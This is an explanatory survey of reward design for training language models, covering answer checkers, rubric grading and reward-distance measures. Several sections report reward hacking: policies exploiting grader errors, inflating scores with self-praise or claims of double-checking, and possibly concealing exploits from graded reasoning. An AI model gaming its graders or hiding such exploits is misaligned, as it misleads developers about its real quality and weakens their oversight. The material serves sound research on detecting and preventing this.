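For some tasks, a short program called a verifier can check whether an answer is right. It can compare the solution to a maths problem with a known number, or run code on a set of tests. Its result can serve directly as the reward, so nobody has to train a model of human preferences. Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, and for these, developers increasingly have a language model grade responses against a checklist.

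### DeepSeek-R1 and the answer checker

*DeepSeek-R1*, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 and published in *Nature* that September, describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason from rule-based rewards alone. Unlike InstructGPT, it was not first trained to imitate human-written answers. Its reward had two equally weighted parts. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known solution or, for programming problems, whether the code passed its tests. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer, but neither part scored the reasoning itself.

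The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compared them with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, and $A_i$ determines how strongly training makes that response more or less likely. If 4 of the 16 responses are correct and all have the right format, $A_i$ is about 1.7 for each correct response and −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

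During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 percent, well above the average human competitor. Later models have scored higher than these 2025 figures. R1-Zero's responses also became much longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches, although it was not directly rewarded for doing so.

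DeepSeek decided against using neural reward models to score whole answers or single steps in reasoning tasks. It had found that they were susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. The checker also allowed the policy to move a long way from its starting point. Every 400 steps, the team replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the latest policy, so the penalty limited how fast the policy changed but not how far it moved in total. This would be riskier with a learned reward model, because its scores are least reliable for text unlike its training data, while a program that only compares two final numbers is unaffected by unusual reasoning.

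### What a correct answer leaves out

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, which its reward didn't penalize because it was based on the final answer. When DeepSeek trained the full R1 model, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer reasoning they can read.

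An answer checker also gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation. One remedy, described in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), is to add criteria that penalize spurious steps in mathematical reasoning even if the final answer is right.

For general requests, such as writing, DeepSeek still used learned reward models. It trained its helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. It had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair four times with the responses in random order, and kept only pairs with a clear difference in average score. To avoid the length bias described earlier, it also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses similar overall. Even so, DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage, because it found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

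### Scores for each step

A process reward model divides a response into steps and scores each one. Under the formal definition in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), a model that scores only the whole response is a special case with a single step. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits Lightman and colleagues (2023) with showing that step-by-step checking improves mathematical reasoning.

To rank complete solutions, the step scores have to be combined into one number. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the estimated probabilities that each step is correct:

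$$r(\text{solution}) = \prod_{t=1}^{K} P(\text{step } t \text{ is correct})$$

Suppose a four-step solution has three steps with a 0.95 probability of being correct and one with 0.30. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.26, which reflects how one bad step can ruin a solution, while averaging them gives 0.79 despite the weak step. But multiplying also penalizes length. A solution with ten steps at 0.95 each scores only 0.60, even though no step looks doubtful.

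Labeling steps is expensive because an expert has to read each one. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an automatic alternative, which projects such as Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM had already used at scale in 2024. A language model completes the solution several times from the same step, and the step's label is the share of attempts that reach the correct answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the label is 0.75.

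This label measures how likely the model is to succeed from that point, not whether the step is correct. A wrong step can get a high label if the model often corrects its own mistakes and still reaches the right answer. On a very hard problem, a correct step may get zero because none of the attempts that continue from it succeeds. In the terms used for robots and games, the label estimates the value of a state under the policy that finishes the run.

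Rewarding a policy with the sum of its step scores also encourages it to add unnecessary steps. Five necessary steps scored 0.9 each earn 4.5 points, and adding ten true but pointless steps, also scored 0.9, raises the total to 13.5. As with the robot that stalled at 90 percent progress, the remedy is to reward the change in score from one step to the next.

A learned step scorer can also be wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains DeepSeek's choice partly by the risk that a policy learns to write incorrect steps that the scorer rates as correct. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* describes estimates based on repeated completions as less susceptible to hacking than learned scores, which makes sense because each estimate relies on checking actual answers. Both kinds of label work best where correctness is a matter of logic. *PRO-Step* deals with questions that require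 looking things up, where a step may be logically valid but unsupported by the retrieved passages, so its reward model evaluates both validity and support.

### Reward models that write out a judgement

The *PRO-Step* reward model is generative, meaning it writes an explanation before giving a verdict. Other generative reward models compare two complete responses this way. People can inspect the explanations, and developers can use more computation on a difficult case by allowing longer reasoning or averaging several judgements, as DeepSeek did with four judgements per pair.

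Written reasoning seems to help most when the judge can work out the answer. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares many reward models on RM-Bench, which pairs good responses with worse ones. On maths, the generative model RM-R1 scored 83.9 percent in its 7-billion-parameter version built on a DeepSeek reasoning model, while Skywork's 2024 scalar model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 54.7 percent. On ordinary chat, the scalar model scored higher, with 69.5 percent against 64.0 percent.

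But the explanation may have little to do with the verdict. Developers often train generative reward models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for picking the response that people preferred. A model can then choose by length or style and write criteria that support its choice. On a dataset with detailed human feedback, Chen and colleagues found that training on the final verdict alone raised verdict accuracy from 72.8 to 74.9 percent but lowered the accuracy of judgements on individual criteria from 58.6 to 54.3 percent.

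The remedy uses a second model that is given both responses and one criterion, but not the verdict. The reward model receives extra reward when its judgement on each criterion matches the second model's. Together with guidance from reference rubrics, this raised accuracy on individual criteria to 65.8 percent and on verdicts to 76.7 percent.

A model's own criteria can also mislead it. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) tested two 8-billion-parameter judges that wrote their own rubrics, or lists of criteria, before choosing between responses. The pairs were difficult ones in which the worse response had the more attractive style.

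| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu 3 judge | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Written by the model, chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Written by the model, rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Written by the model, rated poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly by how well they separated the preferred response from the rejected one, so a "good" rubric was bound to point towards the right answer to some extent. The results still show that the judges followed their rubrics, including the bad ones. Kawabata and Sugawara then trained the judge to decide whether to trust a rubric and to ignore those it didn't trust. According to the abstract, this lets an 8-billion-parameter model match the accuracy it would have with rubrics from a model four times as large. That is true for Qwen3, which averaged 78.5 percent over four benchmarks, compared with 78.4 using the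 larger model's rubrics. It is not true for Tulu 3, which averaged 58.3 percent, compared with 70.4.

### Rubrics as the training reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a policy on medical and scientific questions, using a separate rubric for each prompt. A language model writes each rubric from a reference answer, which stands in for an expert's advice. Each rubric has 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A second language model, GPT-4o mini, grades the policy's responses.

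The team tried two ways to turn the rubric into a reward. In the explicit method, the grader decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a formula adds up the weights of the criteria it meets. In the implicit method, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. The implicit method did better overall, although its score is harder to trace to particular criteria. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked less well than rubrics written for each prompt.

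The researchers also compared sources of rubrics on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which physicians wrote grading criteria. The rubric rows use the implicit method.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's overall score | 23.9% |
| Grader's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
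| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric variant significantly beat a grader that gives one overall score using a reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points. It seems fairer to say that rubrics and reference answers both help. Adding a rubric gains about 8 points when the grader has no reference answer and about 4 when it has one.

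In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini graded the responses both during training and in the final evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would also have scored well in the evaluation.

### How a worse answer can score higher

The explicit method computes

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. Pitfalls are worded positively, so a response earns the points by avoiding them. The following made-up rubric is for a question about a sprained ankle.

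| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to see a doctor if the foot can't bear weight (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises rest (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions wrapping ice in a cloth (important) | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Gives a typical recovery time (optional) | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids recommending an overdose of painkillers (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | No |
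| Score | | 2.9/3.9 = 0.74 | 3.0/3.9 = 0.77 |

The long answer recommends a dangerous dose but still scores higher, because the ice and the recovery time together are worth 1.0. If the rubric didn't mention painkillers, the gap would be wider, with 0.67 for the short answer and a perfect 1 for the long one.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this kind of trade by setting the entire reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion. If the painkiller criterion were marked as essential, the long answer would get zero. This doesn't help if the rubric leaves out the danger.

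A criterion's influence on the total score may also differ from its written weight. Some graders score each criterion as the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". Suppose this score averages 10 for responses that mention ice and −10 for those that don't, while for a vaguer criterion, such as a reassuring tone, the averages are 1 and −1. With equal weights, the ice criterion still has ten times as much influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, tried to correct such differences using the true labels, but in one test this reduced the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3 to 70.3 percent. Scaling up a vague criterion also scales up its noise. Limiting how much any one criterion can contribute worked better.

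### Measuring the grader's mistakes

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) separated two causes of a misleading score. The grader may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. The team, which includes three of the researchers behind *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three frontier models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses with the same rubrics.

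Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

If a policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40 percent. This measure is cautious because it doesn't count a credit that only two of the three members reject.

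| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate is hard to interpret. If a grader makes random mistakes, some criteria will gain credit by chance between two checkpoints even if the policy has learned nothing, and the panel will reject those credits. The rate can also rise because the policy has run out of real improvements, so a larger share of the credited ones are false. The scores are more convincing evidence. Under the weak grader, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had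 lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, the HealthBench score was still rising at the end.

The researchers sorted 53,447 false credits by type. In 36 percent, the response met only part of a criterion that had several requirements. In about 35 percent, the grader read something into the response that wasn't there, and in the rest it accepted a related but different point. For example, a grader might accept general advice about seeking medical help when the criterion requires a specific warning sign. The weak grader produced about seven times as many false credits as the stronger one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same.

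Running a panel of frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a check that needs no outside grader. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sample responses, and measure how much less likely the policy would be to produce them without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such responses without seeing the rubric. In training with the weak grader, it stopped shrinking around the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. A developer could use this as a signal to stop training, which the training reward did not provide.

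### A good grader with an incomplete rubric

The stronger grader did not solve the other problem. For the medical run, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare responses from before and after training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it did not.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its responses had become longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. Training with the weak grader lowered overall quality in medicine by 2.26 points, compared with 0.95 for the stronger grader.

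Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is the mix of criteria in the rubrics. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6 percent. Rubric writers can easily list facts that a good answer should mention, but they can't list every false or irrelevant statement a model might add. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the responses met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of error and unwanted-content criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

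This evidence is a correlation, and the researchers did not test it by retraining with rebalanced rubrics. The panel's verdicts without a rubric also came from language models, which may dislike long answers more than patients do. Still, the finding casts some doubt on improvements in HealthBench scores, including those in *Rubrics as Rewards*. HealthBench's own rubrics put 76.1 percent of their weight on "contains" criteria, so a model can raise its score there in the same way.

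### Cheap graders that worked well

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, September 2026) seems to point the other way. The team used 12 different graders to train Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks, then had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 score the trained policies.

Graders that agreed more with these three reference models did not consistently produce better policies. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-20B as grader scored 0.37 and the one trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46, although GPT-OSS-20B had agreed more with the references. The policy trained with Gemma 4 26B, an open model, scored 0.45. Grading 1,000 tasks with Gemma cost about 45 cents, compared with 133 dollars for Claude Opus 4.6 under the more careful procedure used for evaluation. Averaged over all the tasks, training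 with Gemma produced 95 percent of the improvement achieved with the best grader in each comparison.

The researchers picked Gemma after seeing the training results, which a developer choosing a grader before training wouldn't have. They also tested choosing the cheapest grader that agrees with the reference on at least 80 percent of criteria, which doesn't require training a policy first. This rule captured 82 percent of the improvement on average, but only 46 percent on the full mix of HealthBench tasks.

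Training with some graders made policies worse. The smallest policy ended up well below its starting level when it trained with LFM2 24B, the low-agreement grader that the paper uses as its main warning. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also fell below its starting level when it graded its own responses. Its grades had an F1 score of about 0.76 against the references, where 1 is perfect. Gemma 4 26B had the same F1 score on the same tasks but produced one of the best policies, so the amount of error can't explain the difference between these two results.

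### Random and exploitable errors

A grader that makes random mistakes still favours the better response on average. Suppose it reverses its verdict with probability $p$, whatever the response. If the correct reward is $r$, either 0 or 1, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] = (1-p)\,r + p\,(1-r) = p + (1-2p)\,r$$

If the checker's verdict is wrong at random with probability $p = 0.2$, a good response earns 0.8 on average and a bad one 0.2. This gap is smaller than it would be with a perfect checker, but the good response still earns more on average, and rewording a bad response doesn't make it more likely to pass by luck. In an earlier study of programming tasks, Plesner and two colleagues found that random errors in up to 20 percent of test results lowered accuracy by only about 1 point.

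A rubric reduces random error further by averaging it over criteria. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the errors on different criteria are independent and each has variance $\tau^2$, the variance of the total score is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

For the ankle rubric, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is $3.9^2/3.39$, or about 4.5, so its five unequally weighted criteria average out errors nearly as well as five equally weighted ones would. As with ensembles of reward models, averaging doesn't remove an error that affects all the criteria in the same way.

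Systematic errors behave differently because training can teach the policy to exploit them. Suppose an otherwise accurate grader gives full marks to any response that claims to have been double-checked, and 2 percent of the untrained policy's responses are wrong but make this claim. The grader is then 98 percent accurate on the untrained policy's responses. But training makes these wrong responses more common because they always earn full marks. Once half the policy's responses are wrong and make the claim, the grader is 50 percent accurate.

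Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this situation in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with a language model as the grader and added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had a particular irrelevant feature, so they could track the score without the bonus separately. The table gives the policies' scores on an instruction-following test and on HealthBench after training on each kind of task.

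| Feature with a bonus | Instruction following | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Praise for its own answer | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| A fixed format | 27.3 | No hacking |
| Phrases of blessing | No hacking | 43.2 |

In six of the eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the score without the bonus stalled or fell. Rewarding self-praise left the model worse than before training on both tests. The hacking began between step 68 and step 478. It began earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good responses, probably because ordinary training then also made the feature more common. In the other two settings, the policy hadn't found the bonus by the end of training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the features were too rare in those tasks and that the policy might have found them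 in a longer run.

The difference between random and exploitable errors explains how Gemma and the self-grading Qwen3 model could have equal agreement scores but opposite results, though Plesner and colleagues did not examine which errors the policies exploited. It explains only part of the apparent conflict with Mahmoud and colleagues, because both studies used real graders, whose errors were not purely random.

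The May and September studies conflict less than they seem to, because a cheap grader isn't necessarily a weak one. GPT-4o mini, the weak grader in the May study, is much older than the inexpensive graders that did well in September. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger grader in May, was one of the September study's 12 candidates.

The September runs were also shorter, using about 12,000 prompts each (counting repeats), while the May study's medical runs used about 63,000. A short run can make a grader look safer than it is, because its errors may do little harm until the policy learns to exploit them.

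The September study also could not have detected faults in the rubrics, because its reference models graded the final policies by the same kind of rubric used in training. Its results support using an inexpensive grader of decent quality for a limited run if the rubric is sound. They don't show that a grader's errors will stay harmless in longer training.

### Limiting what the grader decides and sees

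Using exact checks inside the rubric can leave fewer errors to exploit. Yu and colleagues train models that answer questions about images, where a program can verify some criteria, such as a time or a position. For these criteria, a language model only extracts the value from the response, and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model never sees the correct value, since it might copy it instead of finding it in the response. It doesn't see the image either, because it could work out the answer itself and credit the response with it. Compared with checking only the final answer, the complete method raised the average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data.

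In other cases, developers give the grader information that the policy doesn't have. Bhattarai and colleagues give the grader the scientific passage on which a question is based, so it can check facts that the policy has to produce from memory.

The policy's reasoning is a harder case. DeepSeek's helpfulness model scores only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) likewise describes hiding the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) from automated graders. If a grader scores the reasoning, training favours reasoning that looks good to the grader, just as it can favour steps that only look correct. A model might then keep exploiting a flaw in the reward but stop mentioning it, so people who read its reasoning to find such flaws would lose evidence.

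A grader can't penalize harmful content in reasoning that is hidden from it, so DeepSeek's safety model reads the entire response, including the reasoning.

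## Comparing and testing reward models

Plesner and colleagues trained policies with all 12 inexpensive graders to find out which ones worked. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method, which trains a policy on the reward model and then scores the policy on the true objective. It tests what a designer cares about most, but it takes a lot of computation, and the result depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward. If the policy does badly, the reward model may be wrong, or the algorithm may have failed to maximize a good reward.

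Good test results from a trained policy can also be misleading. Suppose a user wants a robot to leave parcels in the porch, with a neighbour if the porch is full, and on the street only as a last resort. If the reward model ranks the street above the neighbour, the error won't show in tests where the porch has room. Gleave and colleagues therefore compare reward functions directly, without training a policy, using a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison).

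### Why subtracting rewards misleads

The simplest way to compare two rewards, averaging the absolute difference between them, can be misleading. Doubling a reward does not change the best behaviour, but the difference between the two versions is as large as the original reward. The difference can also be close to zero when two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reward multiplied by a tiny number and the same reward multiplied by minus that number.

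Shaping can also make subtraction a misleading way to compare rewards, as the three-state example from the beginning shows. The potential-based bonus changes the rewards for moving from A to B, from B to A and from B to the goal G by 4.5, 5 and 5, an average of 4.83, but doesn't change the best policy. The flat bonus changes only one of these rewards, by 5, so its average difference is just 1.67, yet it keeps the agent from ever reaching the goal.

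### How EPIC removes shaping and scale

EPIC first converts each reward into a canonical form that is the same for all its shaped versions:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The states $S$ and $S'$ and the action $A$ are independent random draws. If a designer gives $s'$ a higher potential, the reward for entering $s'$ rises, but the average reward for leaving it falls, and the two changes cancel. The potential of $s$ cancels in the same way. The last term removes any constant.

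To apply this to the example, take the rule "10 for arriving at G, −1 for arriving anywhere else" and extend it to all nine pairs of states, each equally likely. With the potential-based bonus, the move from A to B has a reward of 3.5. The average reward for leaving A is 4.17, the average for leaving B is −0.83, and the average over all pairs is 2.5. The canonical reward is therefore

$$3.5 + 0.9 \times (-0.83) - 4.17 - 0.9 \times 2.5 = -3.67$$

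| Move | Original | Potential-based | Flat bonus | Canonical original | Canonical potential-based | Canonical flat bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 3.5 | 4 | −3.67 | −3.67 | −0.33 |
| B to A | −1 | −6 | −1 | −3.67 | −3.67 | −5.33 |
| B to G | 10 | 5 | 10 | 7.33 | 7.33 | 5.67 |

EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

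$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the correlation, so scale no longer affects the distance. Perfectly correlated rewards are at distance 0, uncorrelated ones at 0.71, and exact opposites at 1. The original reward and its potential-based version are at distance 0. The flat bonus has a correlation of 0.89 with the original, which gives a distance of 0.23.

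### EPIC in a maze

In a simple task where a point moves along a line towards the origin, the EPIC distance between equivalent hand-written rewards was less than 0.001. A natural alternative, which correlates the total rewards of whole runs, gave a distance of 0.56 for one equivalent pair because the runs started in different places.

Gleave and colleagues ran a harder test in the maze that Fu and colleagues had used to test AIRL. They learned rewards by several methods, measured each reward's distance from the true one, and then trained new policies on each learned reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. They also designed a deceptive reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near a spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal.

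| Reward | EPIC, random policy's transitions | EPIC, random and expert transitions | True return, original maze | True return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward values | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
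| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The learned rewards with small distances trained good policies, even in the changed maze. The AIRL results conflict with those of Fu and colleagues, whose state-only reward did transfer to a changed maze. In this experiment, the policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained on the finished rewards did not. Testing only AIRL's own policies would have missed this problem.

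The Mirage reward shows how much EPIC depends on the coverage of the transitions used to compute it. A random policy rarely gets behind the wall, so on its transitions Mirage has a smaller EPIC distance to the true reward than either of the good learned rewards. Adding the expert's transitions reveals the mismatch, because the mixture of the two policies often gets around the wall and then strays from the goal.

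Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits the damage. If $\pi_A$ is the best policy under the true reward $R_A$ and $\pi_B$ the best under the learned reward $R_B$, the true return lost by using $\pi_B$ is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D(R_A,R_B)$$

where $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward and $K$ measures gaps in coverage. If a policy is certain to make some transition at a given moment, and that transition has a 1 percent share of the coverage distribution, $K$ is at least 100. The bound holds for any transition dynamics, so it extends to environments nobody has tested, but it is very loose. If every reward is 1 or −1, no policy can lose more than $2/(1-\gamma)$ anyway, so with $K = 100$ the bound is informative only for distances below 0.00125. The distances of the learned rewards in the maze were all much larger, and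 the better evidence for EPIC is the experiments.

### DARD and STARC

EPIC's averages include moves that no action can produce, such as a jump from A straight to G. A hand-written formula has an answer for these, but a learned network has never seen one. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room, where the network's output is likely to be arbitrary. Their distance, DARD, draws next states from a model of the environment:

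$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here $S'$ is a state the model predicts after $s$, and $S''$ is one it predicts after $s'$. The transition from $S'$ to $S''$ in the last term may still be impossible, but the two states are usually much closer together than those in EPIC's transitions.

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. Policies trained with a network fitted to reward values had a return of 82.3, about the same as the 82.4 from the true reward, while policies trained with a network fitted to preferences reached only 32.8. With transitions from a random policy, EPIC wrongly placed the preference model closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the other model. DARD ranked the two correctly, with 0.064 for the preference model and 0.050 for the other, but such a small difference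 hardly indicates that the preference model's policies would lose 60 percent of the return.

DARD does poorly where neighbouring moves all have nearly the same reward, because noise in the reward model then dominates the comparison. In the maze, the DARD distance between the true reward and a network fitted to it was 0.195, compared with 0.015 for EPIC. Making each time step five times as long reduced the DARD distance to 0.016. Wulfe and colleagues prove that shaping does not affect DARD, but they give no bound on lost return.

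Skalse and colleagues set out to supply a stronger guarantee. STARC, short for standardised reward comparison, is a family of distances that put each reward into a canonical form, divide by its size and measure what difference remains. One way to get the canonical form is to fix any policy $\pi$, even a random one, and compute

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big] - V^\pi(s)$$

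where $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that $\pi$ expects from state $s$. This is the action's advantage under $\pi$. It removes shaping, and it also removes differences in how a reward is spread over chance outcomes. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, rewards of 10 and 0 for the two outcomes have the same effect on expected returns as 5 and 5. EPIC and DARD do not standardize this difference.

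Now consider every pair of policies in which the learned reward ranks the second at least as high as the first. The worst-case regret is the largest true return that a designer could lose by switching from the first to the second, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any STARC distance $d$,

$$L\,d \;\le\; \text{worst-case regret} \;\le\; U\,d$$

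with positive constants $L$ and $U$ that depend on the environment. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low regret. EPIC's bound uses the size of the reward instead of the gap between returns, and a large potential can inflate that size without changing any policy's advantage over another. A promise to lose at most 100 points is worth nothing if the best and worst policies are only 10 points apart.

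Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance can provide a lower bound in every environment. If all actions lead to a random state, for example, every policy is equally good and a wrong reward does no harm. STARC avoids this problem by defining a separate distance for each environment, so a low value in one maze provides no guarantee if a wall is moved.

| | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|
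| Ignores | Scale and shaping | Scale and shaping | Scale, shaping and the spread over chance outcomes |
| Knowledge of the environment | None needed | A transition model | Samples of its transitions |
| Bound on lost return | Upper, scaled by the size of the reward | None proved | Upper and lower, scaled by the range of returns |

In 49,152 comparisons of random rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Estimates in larger environments can be inaccurate. On Reacher, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, though the correct distance is 0. Their estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated true reward, so the order was right, but no one could tell from the 0.90 alone that the shaped and true rewards were equivalent.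 *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) extends this work to cases where the sampled transitions are sparse.

Outside benchmarks, the true reward is rarely available, so a model's distance from it usually can't be measured. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models from different methods and trusting the largest cluster, but models that share an error would also form a cluster. A person can also inspect the reward. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) convert a learned reward into a simpler equivalent one before plotting it, and they found the result often much easier to understand. In the three-state example, rewards of 3.5, −6 and 5 are hard to interpret, but the equivalent rewards of −1, −1 and 10 clearly encourage reaching G.

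### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The easiest way to test a reward model trained on people's choices between responses is to keep some of the comparisons out of training and count how often the model picks the preferred response. *RewardBench* (2024) turned this into a public benchmark covering chat, reasoning and safety. Each case has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. As reward models improved, RewardBench scores became a poor guide to how well they would work in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models when used for training.

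*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to RewardBench with new and harder cases. It uses new prompts from people, while most other benchmarks reuse prompts from tests of finished language models. It has 1,865 cases in six groups: factuality, focus, maths, precise instruction following, safety and ties. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), each case outside the ties group has one chosen response and three rejected ones, so random guessing gives 25 percent accuracy instead of 50.

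Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The change in format alone could explain much of this drop, because most RewardBench 2 prompts require a model to score the correct response above three rejected ones instead of one. A model that scores the correct response above each rejected one 90 percent of the time, independently, would score it above all three only 73 percent of the time.

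Malik and colleagues report that scores on the new benchmark correlate highly with performance in use. This is an improvement on the 2024 finding, but a correlation across good and bad reward models can disappear among the best few, which are the ones developers are likely to choose between. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists a narrower benchmark for mathematical solutions and a broader one, RMB, that covers 49 real-world scenarios.

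### Low error and high regret

A more basic weakness of any test on held-out data is that training a policy changes the data the reward model has to score. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) analyses how a reward model can have a low average error on its data and still produce a policy with high regret.

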